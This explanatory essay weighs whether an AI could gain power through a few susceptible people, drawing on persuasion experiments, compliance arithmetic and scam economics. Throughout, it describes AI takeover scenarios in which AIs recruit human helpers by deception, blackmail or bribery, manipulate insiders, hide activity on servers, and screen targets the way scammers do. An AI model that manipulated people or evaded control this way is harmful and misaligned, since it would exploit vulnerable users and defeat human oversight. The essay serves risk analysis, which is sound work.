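# Whether an AI could gain power through a few susceptible people, without persuading the many

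## The claim that a few compliant people are enough

AI persuasion is an AI system's use of text or speech to try to change what people believe or do. Writers on AI risk care about it because a program on a server cannot itself rent a building, sign for a parcel or walk into an office. Unless it controls machines that can do such things, it needs people to act for it, and the obvious way to get them to help is to talk to them.

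People disagree about how much power an AI could gain this way. Sceptics hold that there is a persuasion ceiling, a limit on how far words alone can move a typical person, however intelligent the speaker. They think this limit is low, so greater intelligence would give an AI little influence over most people. A common reply is that even if an AI cannot persuade the typical person, it can talk to millions and needs only a susceptible minority, the small share of people who will comply with a given request that most would refuse.

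### The case for a ceiling

The economist Bryan Caplan is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself. "Words don't work that way," he says. His example is especially hard for the speaker because the message is tiny, the request is about the worst possible, and the listener has already made up his mind. The more general argument is that intelligence helps a speaker choose better words, but there may be a limit to what even the best words can do. Sceptics compare this to a brilliant chess program playing with only half its pieces, which they expect would lose to a mediocre human.

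They also compare persuasion to hypnosis. By most accounts, there are things a hypnotist cannot make people do, such as harm themselves or others. The subject has to be suggestible and in a setting that prepares them for it, and some of the effect may be people playing along. Similarly, a car salesman can often close a deal with someone who came in wanting a car, but has almost no chance with someone who didn't. If persuasion in general works like this, a cleverer speaker gets more out of people who were already inclined to go along, but does not persuade the rest.

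Much everyday persuasion is also an exchange. An employer offers wages and a friend offers company, while an AI system starts with no money, no standing and no face. Even famous persuaders in history seem to have depended on circumstances. Rasputin's hold over the last Russian tsar and tsarina depended largely on their belief that he could heal their haemophiliac son, and on the tsarina's isolation as a foreigner at court. He had no such hold over other powerful Russians, some of whom murdered him. Sceptics take this as evidence that his influence came from the situation rather than his charisma. But the example is awkward for them, because two susceptible people were in a position to give him a great deal of influence.

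### What experiments show about the average person

Experiments support part of the sceptical view. In 2025 Bocconi University publicised a study by Paul Röttger, Ben Tappin, Kobi Hackenburg and others. They had 24 language models write political messages of about 200 words, then showed them to nearly 26,000 Americans. Reading a single message moved opinion by 5.77 percentage points on average, about as far as a message by a human writer, and the largest models did only slightly better than much smaller ones. The university's article suggested that single messages were close to the limit of how persuasive they could be.

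If persuasion did reach a ceiling, it was a ceiling for single messages. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* that December, reports on conversations between 19 models and 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. The conversations were 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static message. In the preprint, the average effect was 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would reach 15.9. Other supposed sources of great persuasive power added little. Ten times as much computing power in training added an estimated 1.59 points, and information about the individual listener added less than half a point. The researchers mention theories that human persuadability has hard psychological limits, but they don't claim to have found one.

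AI has since become more persuasive than human experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) set AI systems against elite competitive debaters who had picked the issues, been paid to research them and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. When the researchers limited it to human message length and writing speed, its lead over debaters they had specially coached disappeared. So the best evidence for superhuman persuasion shows a lead of a few points, which seems to come mostly from how much a model can write in the time available.

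The same researchers also gave participants a £1 bonus and, after a conversation, let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who had talked with the AI gave 21.3 percentage points more of the bonus, and those who had talked with professional fundraisers gave 6.6 points more. But the share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with the AI than with the fundraisers. The rest of the AI's lead came from donors giving more.

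When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months after the first. This fading hardly matters to someone who wants a single payment, since the money has gone by the time the effect wears off. It matters more to someone who needs a helper to keep working for months. The researchers leave open whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

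These averages don't show how the most susceptible people behave. On a 100-point scale, a mean shift of ten points could come from everyone moving ten points, or from one person in ten moving the full 100 while the others don't move. The experimenters also assigned people to conversations at random, which was necessary to measure an average effect. An AI looking for helpers would choose whom to talk to and whom to drop.

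Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) come closer to the question in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, because they measured what people did. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults, a conversation with an AI raised the share who signed a real petition with their name and email address by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed the most opinions were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose mainly among people who already had. Eight quite different persuasion strategies all worked, with effects between 16.2 and 23.7 points, and the researchers suspect that getting people to engage at all is the harder problem.

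This looks a lot like the customer who came in wanting a car. It partly supports the reply to the sceptics, because it suggests that an AI could make up for limited eloquence by searching for people already inclined to do what it wants. But the request has to match an inclination that somebody has. Many people are inclined to sign a petition against child poverty, or to give away part of a pound they received minutes ago, but far fewer are inclined to give a stranger their employer's passwords.

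### The reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that advanced AI could destroy humanity, made an early version of this claim in his 2008 chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In his scenario, an AI that has become far more intelligent than humans designs new biological molecules and orders them from commercial laboratories. It can't physically carry out the last step, so it has to go online and find at least one person who will accept the delivery and combine the contents, whether for money, because of blackmail or because they believe a false story. That person doesn't have to agree with the AI about anything, or even know that an AI is involved.

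The scenario shows that a plan could depend on one person, but its force comes almost entirely from the science the AI does first. One helper matters so much because the AI has already solved problems that human scientists could not. Without those solutions, the vials the helper receives in the post would be of little use to the AI.

Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) imagines an enormous number of AIs with roughly human abilities, without relying on superhuman science. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. If these AIs turned against people, humans could still switch off their servers. To prevent this, the AIs could recruit human allies through manipulation, deception, threats or sincere promises of good treatment later, and have them rent servers and acquire property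 on the AIs' behalf. Karnofsky argues that the authorities could find the danger very hard to detect because the property would officially belong to humans. The AIs might also use threats to win the cooperation of political leaders or the heads of AI companies.

Karnofsky calls this part of his essay speculative, and human allies are only one of the routes he considers. The AIs might also hide their activity on the servers of the company that runs them. Whether the AIs could get such a foothold is a separate question from whether they could use it to bring about the defeat in his title.

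Neither scenario contradicts Caplan, who named the listener and the request and asked what words could do. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky let the AI choose the listener and, to some extent, the request, and they let it use money, threats and lies as well as argument. Lies are probably the most important of these. A clerk who pays a forged invoice has the same values as before and is doing what she does every day, but she has a false belief about this invoice. So deception could still work even if there were a firm limit on how far words can change a typical person's aims. The point about exchange also doesn't hold for long, because an AI that has obtained some money, honestly or not, can pay people.

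Security specialists call one form of this social engineering, which means getting into a system by deceiving the people who run or use it, for example by posing as a colleague who has forgotten a password.

Such a scheme can use people as victims, accomplices or insiders. Victims give money. Accomplices do tasks such as renting a server, opening an account or carrying a package, and an unwitting accomplice does so without knowing the plan. Insiders have legitimate access to an organisation and are deceived, bribed or coerced into misusing it. One person can fill more than one role, as when a victim who has run out of savings starts passing on other people's money.

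A person's value to an AI seeking power depends on leverage, meaning the money, access or control their compliance yields compared with the effort of getting them to comply. Leverage depends heavily on whether the person has a useful job, permission or asset, such as the right to reset other people's passwords. An AI with a thousand devoted followers would have very little leverage if none of them owned or controlled anything it needed.

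### The five premises

"It only needs a few people" sounds like one claim. It is really a chain of five:

1. The AI can reach a large number of people.
2. Some of them comply with what it asks.
3. Some of those who comply hold useful positions.
4. What they give adds up to something the AI could not otherwise have had.
5. All of this happens before anyone stops it.

Hundreds of millions of people talk with chatbots every week, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, so reaching people looks like the safest step in the argument. But an AI approaching people it has chosen has to get past the login and verification checks on many communication channels and then hold their attention. The participants in the persuasion experiments had signed up and were being paid for their time, unlike most people who get a message from a stranger.

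People who make this argument usually assume too quickly that someone will comply. Whether a few people among millions will say yes depends on the request. The compliance rate, the share of people approached who do what the AI asks, falls as the request becomes more demanding or stranger. For a sufficiently strange request, it could be so low that the AI could approach a million people and probably find nobody willing. The experiments don't help much here because they tested small, respectable requests for a signature or some pence for charity.

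The compliant people also have to be useful, and many may not be. Someone lonely or trusting enough to obey a stranger may have no access to anything valuable, while an administrator who can reset passwords may have been trained to resist this kind of approach. Rasputin found two people who were both susceptible and powerful, but it isn't clear how often an AI could do the same.

How hard this is depends on the role the person plays. Almost anyone with savings could be a victim, but the AI would have to collect many separate sums and keep them. With insiders, a single success might be enough, but few people hold the right position and their employers have reason to watch them. An accomplice needs no special position for most errands, but errands take time, and someone who runs them for weeks may become suspicious.

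An AI that approaches a million people to find ten who comply also contacts 999,990 who don't, and some of them will mention it to a bank, an employer or the police. People warn each other, whereas software stays vulnerable to the same trick until somebody patches it. Those who worry about AI answer that it needs to succeed only once. This is a good answer if one success gives the AI something lasting, such as a server that nobody knows it controls. It is much weaker if the AI has to keep going back for more money or help, since every return gives somebody another chance to catch it.

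## The arithmetic of rare compliance

If an AI makes the same request of N people, and each has a probability p of complying, the expected number who comply is N × p. If it asks 500 people for something that one person in a hundred will do, about five will do it.

To find the chance that at least one person complies, start with the chance that nobody does. Each person refuses with probability 1 − p. If their decisions are independent, all N refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one yes is

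1 − (1 − p)^N

If an AI asks 500 people and each has a 1% chance of complying, the chance that all of them refuse is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. The AI therefore has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one person who complies. The 1% is only an illustration, but companies do measure this kind of rate by sending their own staff fake phishing messages, which pose as trustworthy to make the recipient click, log in or pay.

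When p is small, the chance that at least one person complies depends almost entirely on the expected number who will. That chance is 63% if the expected number is one and 95% if it is three. The table gives this chance for three sizes of audience. The largest is the 1.2 billion people who use OpenAI's products each week, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026).

| Compliance rate | 500 people | 1 million people | 1.2 billion people |
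| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 99.3% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.05% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.0005% | 1% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.000005% | 0.01% | 11% |

With a big enough audience, an AI could find someone to do something almost everyone would refuse. But if only one person in 10 billion would comply, even an audience of 1.2 billion probably includes no one who would.

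Nobody knows p for the requests that matter, and experiments are badly suited to finding it. If researchers ask n people for something and all of them refuse, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. The largest persuasion experiment described above had 76,977 participants. If all of them had refused an outrageous request, the researchers could have concluded, with the same confidence, only that fewer than about one person in 26,000 would agree. Among 1.2 billion people, that could mean anywhere from zero to 47,000 people. Whether someone among a billion people will say yes therefore depends on p, and knowing the size of the population doesn't help anyone estimate it.

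It also matters why people comply. Perhaps one person in a hundred always says yes to this request, or perhaps everybody says yes one time in a hundred, when they are tired or distracted. If the AI asks 500 people once each, the chance of at least one yes is the same in both cases. But suppose it can reach only 50 people, such as the staff of a small company, and asks each of them ten times. If susceptibility is a fixed trait, repeating the request doesn't help, and the AI has about a 40% chance that any of the 50 will comply. If susceptibility depends on the moment, asking 50 people ten times works as well as asking 500 people once. Real people are presumably a mixture, and someone who has refused three times is probably more suspicious the fourth time.

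### What an average can hide

Persuasion experiments mostly report averages, which don't show how the effect varies from person to person. *Causal quartets* (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023) illustrates this with four graphs that all have an average effect of 0.1. The effect is 0.1 for everybody in the first graph and varies between 0 and 0.2 in the second. In the third, it is strongly positive for some people and strongly negative for others. In the fourth, it is zero for nearly everybody and very large for a few.

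One hypothetical example is a drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. The 25-point gain is an average across patients, since each patient either lives or dies. Among 1,000 patients, the drug might save 250, while 300 would have lived and 450 would have died with or without it. It might instead save 350 people and kill 100.

A mean shift of 0.1 on a 100-point scale could be a shift of 0.1 points in everyone or of the full 100 points in one person in 1,000. If the scale measures the chance of voting yes in a referendum, the two patterns have nearly the same effect, since either adds about 1,000 votes among a million voters. If it measures how willing bank employees feel to open the vault for a stranger, the difference matters a great deal, because one employee who shifts the full 100 points can open the vault, while it stays shut if the whole staff feels 0.1 points more willing.

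The vault example works because people act only when they are very willing. If each employee had instead become 0.1 percentage points more likely to open the vault, asking 1,000 of them would get one vault opened on average, just as if one employee had been completely converted. So you can't infer a compliance rate from a shift in opinion unless you also know how close people already were to acting.

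If nobody moves backwards, the average shift limits how many people can have moved a long way. With a mean shift of 0.1 points, at most one person in 1,000 can have moved the full 100. But this limit is too loose to be much use. For the 9.4-point average effect of the AI conversations described above, it would allow 94 people in every 1,000 to have moved all the way, far more than anyone worried about a susceptible minority needs to claim. If some people move backwards, the limit no longer holds.

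Researchers would find it hard to look for the tail directly because they can't observe what the same person would have done without the conversation, so they have to compare groups. Gelman and colleagues note that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating how an effect differs between groups takes 16 times as many participants as estimating the average effect. They also note that medical researchers often restrict a trial to the patients they expect to benefit most, which raises the average. For the same reason, an AI that could recognise susceptible people would get a higher compliance rate than an experiment on a random sample.

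None of this is evidence that the tail exists.

### A close election

Small average effects can still yield a lot of power. Suppose 10 million people vote, and that without interference candidate B would beat candidate A by 5,009,500 votes to 4,990,500. Every voter who switches takes a vote from B and gives one to A, so A needs 9,501 switchers to win. If an AI talked to all 10 million voters and raised the average voter's chance of choosing A over B by 0.1 percentage points, about 10,000 votes would move from B to A, and A would win by about 1,000.

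In the study that Bocconi University publicised, a single written message moved opinion by 5.77 points, far more than a tenth of a point. But that study was about political issues rather than candidates, and votes are probably harder to shift. If the effect on votes were only a tenth as large, or 0.577 points, the AI would need to reach about 1.65 million of the 10 million voters, which a popular chatbot could plausibly do.

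So small average effects don't show that AI persuasion can't matter. But this is still mass persuasion, and it doesn't support the claim that an AI needs only a few people. Although the 10,000 switchers are a small share of the electorate, the AI had to talk to millions of people to get them. None of the switchers held a useful position. Each supplied one vote, and anyone else's vote would have counted the same.

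The scheme also has the weaknesses of mass persuasion. If the persuasion ceiling were half as high, the AI would get 5,000 switchers instead of 10,000, and A would lose. B's supporters could use AI to push voters the other way. The AI needs the election to be close, which it can't arrange and probably can't predict precisely. If B were really ahead by two percentage points, A would need about 100,000 switchers.

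A plan that depended on a few people might target an official who certifies the vote count. That official's compliance could be worth more than thousands of votes, but there are very few such officials.

### People in useful positions

To allow for this, let q be the share of people who hold a useful position, and let p now be the compliance rate among those people. The expected number of useful people who comply is then N × q × p.

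If one in 100,000 of the 1.2 billion weekly users holds the position the AI needs, that is 12,000 people. If one in 1,000 of those would comply, that leaves 12 on average, and the chance that nobody would comply is about six in a million. Both fractions are guesses, chosen to show how the filter works.

Even 1.2 billion is a generous estimate of how many people the AI could reach. To reach them all, it would have to be the model behind every one of those conversations, and its copies in separate conversations would have to pursue the same plan. A model that had escaped onto a rented server would start with no users. Chatbots also mostly respond only when people write to them. According to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026), OpenAI now offers agents called dots, which are always on and act without a prompt, but only on paid plans. A little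 over 100 million people pay for ChatGPT. Applying the same two fractions to them gives an average of about one useful person, with a 37% chance of none.

The next table changes the other assumptions.

| Assumption | People in the position | Compliance rate among them | Expected number | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting example | 12,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 12 | over 99.99% |
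| Only paying subscribers | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 63% |
| Position is 100 times rarer | 120 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Holders are ten times warier | 12,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 | 70% |
| Request is much costlier | 12,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.12 | 11% |
| Costlier request and warier holders | 12,000 | 1 in 1 million | 0.012 | 1.2% |

If holders were ten times less likely to comply, the AI would still have a good chance, because it needs only one and the original guesses implied that about 12 would comply. Once the expected number drops below one, the chance of success falls almost in proportion to it. Two plausible changes to the guesses take the AI from near certainty to about one chance in a hundred. Anyone sure of the answer either way is probably too confident about p, the chance that a given holder complies.

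We would learn more here from the imaginary experiment with 76,977 refusals. Its result would be consistent with up to 47,000 willing people among all 1.2 billion users, but with an expected number of at most about 0.5 among the 12,000 in the useful position, assuming they are no more compliant than the participants.

Probably the most important unknown is how steeply compliance falls as requests become more demanding. Compliance with small requests can be high. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), when chatbots subtly steered participants towards sponsored products, between 28.7% and 50.6% chose one, depending on the model, compared with the 20% expected by chance. (The differences between models were not statistically significant.) But choosing one product over another takes little sacrifice, so these rates are almost no guide to how many people would risk their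 jobs.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes an experiment with somewhat more demanding requests. Participants state a belief about public policy, finance or health, discuss it with a model for at least five turns, and state their belief again. The researchers then ask for a commitment in principle, followed by one involving money. This could show how much compliance drops between agreeing and paying, although paying a little money in a study is much easier than betraying an employer.

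Rates from one setting may not carry over to another, either. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found that results varied substantially between studies, and suggested that the subject and the amount of back-and-forth may matter a great deal. An AI would presumably look for the least demanding request that still got it what it needed. Deception helps because it makes a demanding request look minor, as with the clerk and the forged invoice.

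People in useful positions may also be warier than everybody else, since employers train them and have reason to pick careful people. But knowing a lot about a subject may not protect them much. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI argued for wrong answers in physics, logic and probability. People with more expertise in a subject were no better at resisting. People who enjoy effortful thinking resisted better, and the AI's success rate was 3.9 percentage points lower for each standard deviation higher they scored on this trait. This is only indirect evidence about sensitive jobs, because expertise in physics is very different from training to recognise fraud. Some useful positions may also attract unusually compliant people, such as help-desk jobs, which involve helping callers who say they are locked out.

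So far we have assumed that the AI needs only one person, which is the easiest case for it. If it would find 12 compliant people on average and its plan needs at least ten, it has about a 76% chance of finding enough. If the plan needs at least 20, the chance falls to about 2%. Rules that require several people to approve an action also make the plan harder to carry out, because the AI then needs compliant people in the right positions at the same time.

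### When everyone refuses for the same reason

The formula for the chance of at least one yes assumes that people decide independently, which is often false. If an AI tells 500 people the same story, they may all notice an obvious hole in it. A spam filter may block all 500 messages. One recipient may report the message or warn the others before anyone complies.

Suppose there is a 90% chance that nobody falls for the story and a 10% chance that it is good enough to fool one person in ten. The average compliance rate is still 1%, and the expected number among 500 people is still five. But the chance of at least one yes is about 10%, compared with over 99% if each person independently had a 1% chance of complying. Approaching five million people wouldn't help, because they would all hear the same story, which probably doesn't work.

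Correlation also means that when the story does work, it fools about 50 of the 500 people rather than five. So correlated decisions make it more likely that the AI recruits nobody and also more likely that it recruits a large group. This mostly hurts a plan that needs one insider, but it could help a plan that needs dozens of accomplices, because with independent decisions at a 1% rate the AI would almost never get dozens from 500 people.

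An AI with a bad story can try different ones. If each of ten stories has an independent 10% chance of being good, there is a 65% chance that at least one is. But if the same model writes all ten, they may share weaknesses, and the first failure may put people on their guard against the rest. An AI is in a much better position if it can experiment quietly, without its first failure making the news, on people who don't talk to each other or to anyone who could respond.

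A huge N therefore also helps an AI less than it seems to, because ten million people who use the same bank, read the same warnings and get their messages through the same filter do not give it ten million independent chances.

### What the published rates measure

AI companies have published some figures for rare behaviour among their users, though these do not directly measure p in the formula. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and around 0.15% show signs of potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* applied these rates to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time, which gave 560,000 and 1.2 million people. With 1.2 billion users, the same rates would give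 840,000 and 1.8 million.

OpenAI warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods and users did, so the rates may well be different now. Rare conditions are also hard to count. The company compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Suppose the test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. Among a million people, it will find 99 of the 100 who are sick, but also flag about 10,000 who are healthy. In the same way, a system that wrongly flagged one ordinary user in 2,000 would produce a rate of 0.05% from those errors alone, most of the 0.07%. The system can also miss real cases, so the true rate could be higher or lower.

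Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused these conditions, because many people have a mental illness whether or not they use a chatbot. Platformer cites an estimate that nearly a quarter of Americans have one in any given year. The cause may not matter much to whether an AI could find vulnerable people, though it matters more to whether an AI could make people vulnerable.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI models to classify conversations rather than users. Their sample was 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of them, for instance because Claude confirmed a user's delusion or supplied fabricated information. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example because they were in an acute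 crisis. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs and 300,000 involving severe vulnerability.

These are counts of conversations, so a person in crisis who starts five in a day is counted five times. The classification is also rough. Over 95% of the AI's ratings were within one level of human ratings on a four-level scale, but a "moderate" case rated "severe" would still be within one level. If even a small share of the moderate cases were misrated this way, they could make up much of the small severe group.

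The bigger problem is that neither company measured whether users would serve an AI's own aims. Sharma and colleagues found that distorted beliefs most often came from sycophancy. Claude emphatically agreed with things the user already believed or wanted to believe, and rarely made things up from scratch. Users typically sought this agreement and built on it. The AI was mostly following the user in these conversations, which is different from getting the user to pursue a goal of the AI's own.

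In 0.048% of conversations, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief, and in some cases had acted on it. Some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, users had acted in ways that didn't fit their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The researchers think both figures are probably underestimates, since people often don't come back to tell a chatbot how things turned out. These cases suggest that some people will risk personal loss after a chatbot encourages them. But these users' actions concerned their own fears, hopes and relationships, and it is unclear how many would have risked as much for a purpose the AI had introduced.

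In a rarer group of conversations, users seemed more obedient. Some called Claude "Master", asked its permission for everyday decisions and said that it knew best. An AI with its own aims might find such people useful, but some of these conversations were role play. The classifier also picked up conversations in which the user played the master and Claude the servant.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows why it helps to separate exposure, meaning the opportunities for harm, from the harm itself. OpenAI had also reported that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a separate figure from the one for attachment. Mengesha and colleagues used it to estimate that Americans had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million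 in 2025. They estimated that the chatbot responded badly in 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Exposure tripled while harm rose by a factor of about 1.7, so someone who looked only at exposure would have badly overestimated the growth in harm. These numbers are rough, since one user can have several such conversations and the researchers applied ChatGPT's rates to other chatbots.

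The figures for psychosis, attachment and vulnerability suggest how many people an AI might try to exploit, but not how many would comply. If one in 100,000 of the 1.8 million users who might be unusually attached to ChatGPT holds the position the AI needs, that is 18 people. If one in ten of those would do what the AI asked, it could expect about two. If one in 1,000 would, it could expect about 0.02, so it would probably find nobody. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% doesn't help to choose between these rates, because it measures attachment rather than what attached people would do when asked to make a sacrifice. Fraudsters who pose as lovers or friends routinely make such requests.

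## How scams find the people who will pay

Scammers have the same problem as an AI looking for a susceptible minority. Most of the people they contact will never pay, and the few who will are hard to tell apart from the rest. Still, some people give their life savings to strangers, far more than the persuasion experiments asked of anyone.

### Why an implausible story can pay

One kind of scam email offers the recipient a share of a large fortune that is stuck in West Africa. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley (2012) asked why scammers kept telling this story when they could just as easily have claimed to be from Switzerland. Of the emails on a website that collects scams, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

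Herley's explanation is that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a correspondence that takes up the scammer's time. Someone who asks questions for two weeks and then backs out costs the scammer money and pays nothing. An absurd story puts such people off before they reply, and those who answer anyway are unusually likely to pay. Herley thinks a more believable email would attract more victims, but also so many people who eventually back out that the scammer would earn less.

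In his model, a share d of the population is viable, meaning that they would pay if the scammer pursued them. The scammer pursues a share t of the viable people and a share f of everyone else. Each success brings a net gain G, and each failure costs C. With N people, the expected profit is

N × [d × t × G − (1 − d) × f × C]

which is positive only if

d/(1 − d) > (f/t) × (C/G)

The ratio f/t measures how well the scammer chooses whom to pursue. It is 1 if he pursues people at random, and close to 0 if he pursues hardly anyone who won't pay.

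Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable, a success brings in $2,000 and a failure costs $20. A scammer who pursued every viable person could then pursue at most about 1% of the others without losing money. Among a million people, the 100 viable ones would bring in $200,000, but pursuing all the rest would cost nearly $20 million.

The figure of one in 10,000 is Herley's guess for the Nigerian scam, and he thinks the true share may be a tenth of that or less. He didn't test the explanation by sending out different emails to see which earned more. Scammers may keep using the old story just because it has worked before.

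### What cheaper conversation changes

If an AI does the talking and a failure costs 20 cents, the limit on f/t rises to about 1, so the scammer can pursue everyone without losing money. The 100 viable people still bring in $200,000 and the 999,900 failures cost $199,980, leaving a profit of $20.

He would earn more by still choosing whom to pursue, but he could be much less choosy. Herley's curves allow a comparison. Imagine a scammer who, given one viable person and one who isn't, can tell which is which 90% of the time. If he pursues whatever number of people is most profitable, the results for a population of a million are roughly these:

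| | Failure costs $20 | Failure costs 20 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People pursued | 300 | 182,000 |
| Victims found, out of 100 | 5 | 82 |
| Profit | $4,500 | $127,000 |

The population is equally gullible in both columns, and the scammer is equally good at recognising victims. At $20, 95 of the 100 viable people escape because looking for them would cost too much. So the number of people who fall for scams today may understate how many would if conversation were nearly free.

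Lower costs also help a scammer who starts with little money. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds and each failure costs $20, someone with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before finding a victim. At 20 cents per failure, the same money would pay for 50,000 attempts.

Another obstacle is that scammers need examples of victims to learn to recognise them, and examples are scarce when victims are rare. Herley calls this a Catch-22. An AI that could talk to almost anyone would collect examples much faster, and if it learned from those conversations whom to exploit, it could then search for victims with even less effort.

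But pursuing someone takes more than talking. A pursuit that fails late may use up a false identity or a bank account. Pursuing 182,000 people instead of 300 also gives far more people a chance to report the scam. If rival scammers had the same tools, they would compete for the same 100 victims, and the public would probably become warier, which would lower d.

When a smaller share of people are viable targets, a scammer loses more than one might expect, because he finds fewer of them and also has to be more selective. In one of Herley's examples, cutting the viable share from one in ten to one in 100 cuts the number of victims by a factor of almost 24. Herley therefore suggests that people could do a lot of good by pretending to be victims and wasting scammers' time. That defence would be much weaker against an AI whose time costs almost nothing.

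### From first message to empty account

Scammers now often combine romance and investment fraud in one scheme. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed five victims and 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. They divide the scheme into three stages: Hook, Line and Sinker.

In the Hook, workers contact large numbers of people, for instance through dating profiles or texts that seem to have gone to the wrong number. They ask each person about their age, job, family, hobbies and investing experience. The team then carries on with those who have money and seem lonely, eager to connect and not very sceptical, and drops those who have little money, seldom reply or keep expressing doubts.

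The Line takes weeks or months. The worker poses as a wealthy, attractive friend or partner who writes every day, shares the victim's interests and gradually starts offering financial advice. In the Sinker, senior staff take over and steer the victim to a fake investment platform. It shows early gains, and the victim can often withdraw some real money. The scammers then press the victim to invest much more. When the victim tries to withdraw a larger sum, they invent fees or technical problems until the victim runs out of money or gives up.

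Unlike the Nigerian email, a misdirected text is an ordinary opening. Herley's model suggests why scammers can afford to use it. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 23,159 complaints about romance and other confidence fraud in 2025, with reported losses of $929 million (FBI, 2026). That is about $40,000 per complaint, 20 times the $2,000 in the example above. A scammer who gains 20 times as much from each success can spend 20 times as much on each failure, or $400 instead of $20, without choosing targets more accurately. He can therefore start conversations with doubters and weed them out over the first few days.

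Victims give a stranger their savings in stages. They make a small investment on the advice of someone they trust, get some of it back, and then make a larger one. Each request looks reasonable after the one before, so more people end up paying the whole sum than would agree to it at the start. An AI might use the same gradual approach to get things other than money, but a request to break an employer's rules is harder to present as good for the victim.

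### Who pays, and who pays again

People aged 60 and over reported losing $7.7 billion to internet crime in 2025, compared with $4.6 billion for people in their thirties and forties, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. The older group's average loss was over $38,500 (AgriNews, 2026). Older people tend to have more savings, which scammers look for, so these figures don't show that older people are easier to fool.

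Educated people can fall for scams too. UN News (2026) reports that the Sawyers, an Australian couple, lost over $2.5 million after clicking on an advert for a cautious-sounding investment. Kim Sawyer, a former university professor, recalled that the scammer had a British accent and used all the right financial terms.

Different people also fall for different stories. Herley imagines 10,000 scams, each working on a different 1 in 10,000 people. Everyone would be vulnerable to something, but under his assumptions about costs and gains, the most profitable strategy would still catch fewer than 1% of people. Scammers would have too much trouble working out which story suited which person. An AI that could easily try several stories on each person, or learn enough about them to pick the right one, would reduce this protection.

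Nobody seems to have a good figure for how often scam victims are victimised again. Repeated payments are normal even within a single investment scam. There are also recovery scams, in which someone offers to get a victim's lost money back for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about cryptocurrency recovery scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion, according to Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site. That is about $133,000 per complaint, high enough that it may include money lost in the original fraud.

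Herley suggests that people who have fallen for one scam may be more likely to fall for a recovery scam. If so, a list of past victims would be very valuable. If one in 100 of them would pay another $2,000, a scammer could pursue everyone on the list, lose $20 on each person who didn't pay, and still make a tiny profit.

### How much money scams take

Americans reported losing $20.877 billion to internet crime in 2025, in just over a million complaints to the FBI, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Crypto fraud tops FBI's annual crime report* (2026). Investment fraud made up $8.6 billion of this. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reported that about 453,000 of the complaints concerned fraud. That is roughly one for every 750 Americans.

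The US Federal Trade Commission counted 3 million fraud reports and $15.9 billion in losses for the same year. Investment scams accounted for about half of the losses, according to the FTC's testimony to Congress, *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026). Adding the FTC's total to the FBI's would count some losses twice, because the FTC's database includes complaints made to the FBI.

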